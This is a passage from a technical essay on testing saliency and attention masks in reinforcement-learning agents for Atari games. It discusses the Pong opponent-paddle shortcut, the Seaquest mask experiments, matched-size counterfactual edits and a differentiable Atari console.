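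The design of these studies carries over to soft masks, since it works with any heatmap that a researcher can compute for a new frame. But SSINet's decoder learned from ordinary play, so if its mask stays the same when the score changes erratically, the decoder may have failed to follow a change in the agent.

### The hidden opponent in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger example of a plausible map failing. Importance maps for its Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible and let the opponent keep playing, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play.

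The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this from agents they had designed, whose decisions follow a readable tree of rules. One tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

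Hiding the opponent leaves some doubt, because a missing paddle might confuse any agent. A second variation, LazyEnemy, keeps every object visible but stops the opponent's paddle from moving while the ball is on its way to the agent, so only the relation between the paddle and the ball changes. According to Blüml and colleagues, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value whenever the ball's horizontal speed in memory is positive. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that agents do worse in this version too, and notes that an agent relying on the ball's position and speed would be unaffected.

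Delfosse and colleagues also checked that an agent can play without seeing the opponent. When they trained their rule-based agents without information about the opponent, the agents scored 17.5 on average in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had it. The agents trained without it also played well when the opponent was invisible. The drop in the original agents' scores is therefore good evidence that they relied on the opponent's paddle.

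This result doesn't show that the opponent's paddle mattered more to the agents than the ball, since nobody hid the ball or froze its displayed position. Pong allows an unusually direct comparison because both heights use the same units. A tester could move only the ball up by 10 pixels, then only the opponent's paddle, and see which change has more effect on the agent's next move. The correlation of 0.996 between the two heights means they rarely differ much in training, so small displacements would be safer.

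### A fish and an oxygen gauge

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a soft mask by changing the scene. Its agent, Mask-Attention A3C, has one branch that chooses the action and another that estimates the value of the current state. Each branch has its own mask. A small layer followed by a sigmoid gives every location a number between 0 and 1, and the branch multiplies its feature maps by these numbers. The masks are trained with the rest of the agent.

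Itaya and colleagues ran this kind of test in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. After the agent had destroyed a fish, they put a fish back into the image. The policy mask and the value mask both highlighted it, and the agent attacked it. In another sequence, they added a full oxygen gauge just before the submarine was due to refill. In the next frame, the policy mask showed no attention to the gauge. The value mask took longer to respond, covering the whole gauge only in the third and fourth frames after the change. The submarine kept rising for two frames and then descended.

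They conclude that the policy mask shows what contributes to the action in the current state, while the value mask reflects the game over time. The different reactions are a good reason to keep the two masks separate, because averaging them would have hidden the difference. But the timing doesn't fit their conclusion very well. The policy mask changed at once, but the submarine changed direction only when the value mask changed. The agent's memory may have delayed its response, but if so, the policy mask in a single frame doesn't fully explain the action in that frame.

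The experiment also altered only the picture. In the game's memory the fish was still dead and the oxygen still low, so the edits did not change the game state as Atrey and colleagues use the term. They can show how the agent reacts to a gauge that looks full, but not how having more oxygen would affect return, because the submarine's actual oxygen didn't change.

### Why a reaction in the mask is not a measure of importance

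The gauge shows the problem with inferring a feature's importance from the mask's reaction. The full gauge apparently made the submarine turn around, a large effect, yet the policy mask was dark over the gauge. A reader who saw only the mask after the change might think the gauge had become irrelevant.

A new object changes the frame, and both the mask and the action depend on the frame, so both can change without one causing the other. A post hoc mask can't cause the action, because the agent doesn't use it. A built-in mask can, but the object can also affect the action by changing the feature maps that the mask multiplies.

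A tester can separate the two routes by adding the object while holding the mask at its old values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent fires with probability 0.20 when there is no fish and 0.80 when there is one. If the tester adds the fish but keeps the old mask, the probability is 0.70. The fish's total effect is 0.60, and the change in the mask accounts for 0.10 of that. In another agent, the change in the mask could account for nearly all of the effect. To compare the fish with the gauge, the tester needs the total effect of each, regardless of how much comes through the mask.

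Itaya and colleagues also inverted the policy mask, replacing each value M with 1 − M while the agent played. Average scores fell by more than 90 percent in all six games. In Breakout, the average fell from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 for random play. The trained agent therefore depends heavily on its mask, but the test gives little evidence about whether the mask ranks features correctly, because inversion changes almost every value at once and the later layers had never received features scaled this way. A gentler test would swap the mask values of two objects and leave the rest unchanged.

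### Comparing two features

To compare the ball with the score display, the tester saves game states from many separate episodes. From each state, the tester runs an unchanged version, one with the ball changed and one with the score display changed.

If the agent receives four stacked frames, the change has to be consistent across all of them. Moving the ball only in the newest frame makes it appear to have jumped, and the agent may react to its apparent speed instead of its position. Moving the ball by the same amount in all four frames preserves its speed.

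The immediate effect is the difference between the agent's move probabilities before and after the change. One measure that uses all the moves is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) is the original probability of move a, q(a) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over all moves. D is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent switches entirely to moves it would never have made. The numbers in the next table are invented.

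| Version | Left | Stay | Right | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ball moved | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score changed | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In this state, the ball has the larger effect. The tester repeats the comparison over all the saved states and averages each feature's D.

Return has to be measured separately from action, because the two can rank features differently. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a junction where a sign determines which way the agent turns, but both roads are equally good. The agent's own value estimate can't replace playing the game to the end. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes a task where the best action is the same in every state. No feature can help an agent perform better in this task, yet a Shapley analysis of the value function still credits one of them.

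Moving the ball and letting the game continue changes both the agent's input and the game itself. If the ball is now out of reach, the player loses it no matter what the agent sees, so the return falls even for an agent that ignores the ball. Changing the score display doesn't affect the game's physics, so comparing how the two changes affect the return would be unfair.

One solution is to change only what the agent sees. At every step, the tester copies the game state, moves the ball in the copy and shows the agent the resulting frame. The agent's move is then applied to the original game. The agent therefore acts on wrong information in an otherwise normal game, and the fall in return shows how much it relied on the ball's position. The tester can change the displayed score in the same way. This also prevents an edited score from counting as reward, which could happen in environments that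 calculate reward from changes in the score. Making the opponent invisible in Pong works similarly, because the opponent keeps playing normally.

A change that lasts one frame may have no measurable effect on the return, while one that lasts a whole episode may lead the agent into situations it has never seen. Several durations are therefore worth trying, with the same ones used for both features.

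### Agents that remember

These comparisons are harder when the agent is recurrent, meaning that it carries memory from one step to the next. Atrey and colleagues used agents without memory and warn that their method would not work well for a recurrent agent if the game is changed repeatedly, because the agent can remember earlier changes. If a tester moves the ball and later changes the score in the same run, the agent may still be reacting partly to the ball's move when it responds to the new score.

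The remedy is to save the agent's memory with the game state and restore both before every change, so that the agent faces each change with the same memory. But that memory still comes from the unedited game. If the agent remembers the ball on the left and suddenly sees it on the right, it may respond to the jump, or it may rely on its memory and hardly respond at all.

The tester should therefore record the effect after, say, 1, 5 and 20 steps. If the score has the larger effect at first and the ball has the larger effect later, a single ranking leaves out that change. After the first step, the edited and unedited games may also differ in other ways because the agent has made different moves. To measure only the effect of the changed information, the tester can show the agent frames from the unedited game with only that feature altered, and not carry out the agent's moves until the measurement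 is over.

### Making unlike changes comparable

Moving the ball by 20 pixels and raising the score by 100 points are changes measured in different units. If the first change has a larger effect, the ball may matter more, or the tester may have changed it more.

A tester can practically scale each change by how much the feature normally varies. If the ball's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels and the score has one of 100 points, then moving the ball 20 pixels counts as the same size of change as adding 100 points to the score. The tester can instead replace each feature's value with its value from a randomly chosen frame and average the effect over many frames. This works for features without a natural scale, such as the shape of the wall, and the tester doesn't have to choose the size of the change. Taking the replacement from a similar stage of the game avoids some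 impossible combinations of features, but it makes the changes smaller for features that vary mostly between stages, like the score.

Neither choice guarantees a stable ranking, so it is better to test several sizes. The following values of D are invented.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Ball | Score display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

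The score display matters more than the ball when the changes are small, but less when they are larger. An agent could behave like this if it had memorised which moves follow which exact scores, one of the explanations Atrey and colleagues considered in Amidar. Any change to the digits, however small, would then disrupt it. A soft mask has only one value per object in each frame, so it can't represent both rankings. If the mask ranks the ball first, this table supports that ranking for changes of about half a standard deviation or more.

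A control can show whether the agent is reacting to the meaning of the new score or just to unfamiliar pixels. The tester redraws the original score in a slightly different shade, so that a similar number of pixels change. If this has the same effect as a new score, the score's value probably doesn't matter to the agent.

Comparing returns is harder still, because some changes make the game more difficult for everyone. HackAtari mostly uses changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, such as stopping the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. Blüml and colleagues checked this with about 130 people, who practised an original game and then played a variation of it. People improved on 13 of 15 games, while the agents did worse on most. When an agent does worse on a variation that people find easier, added difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. Blüml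 and colleagues also subtracted the score that random play achieves in each version, to correct for points that take no skill.

Even so, they acknowledge that HackAtari has no standard scale of difficulty across its variations, which makes the size of a drop in score hard to interpret. If an agent loses 60 percent of its score when one object changes colour and 40 percent when another stops moving, we can't conclude that the first object matters more to the agent. Making the same kind of change to both objects, at several matched sizes, would allow a much better ranking.

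### An Atari console with known wiring

Every test so far treats the agent as unknown and estimates the importance of its features from experiments. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) presents a fully known game console, though not a fully known agent. It rebuilds the Atari 2600 as two programs through which a computer can calculate gradients. On all 64 games tested, both programs exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a standard emulator.

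A console normally has no useful gradients because its processor works in discrete steps. For example, a program either takes a branch or doesn't. Maier and colleagues keep these exact steps when running the game forward and calculate the gradient as if each step were slightly smooth. The picture is therefore always correct, but the gradient is only a substitute for a derivative that the real machine doesn't have.

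They tried this on the path from the joystick to the screen in Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number, which an infinitesimal push doesn't change. That zero would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When they spread the position smoothly over neighbouring columns, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement also gave the correct control, with equal and opposite values for right and left and zero for up and down.

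Maier and colleagues could tell that the zero was wrong and the second answer was right because they know how the console works. Nobody has that knowledge of a trained agent. The ground truth covers how the program, the memory and the joystick produce the picture, but not how an agent processes it. They state that they neither rank explanation methods nor study a learned agent, so their results are not evidence for or against soft masks.

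The system could still help test a mask. If it were connected to an agent, a tester could estimate how the agent's action responds to the ball's position in the game's memory, instead of to thousands of separate pixels. The agent's half of that calculation would be as uncertain as any other gradient, so the tester would have to confirm the estimate by moving the ball. If the agent were hand-built with a known rule, both halves would be known, and the tester could score a mask's ranking against the right answer.

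Rebuilding the console also revealed that, in one game, the standard emulator filled part of the cartridge's memory with random numbers based on the clock, even when the user had fixed the random seed. The game's demonstration sequence therefore looked different on every run. A tester comparing an edited run with an unedited one could mistake such a difference for the effect of the edit. The tester can detect this problem before editing anything by running the game twice from the same saved state with the same moves.
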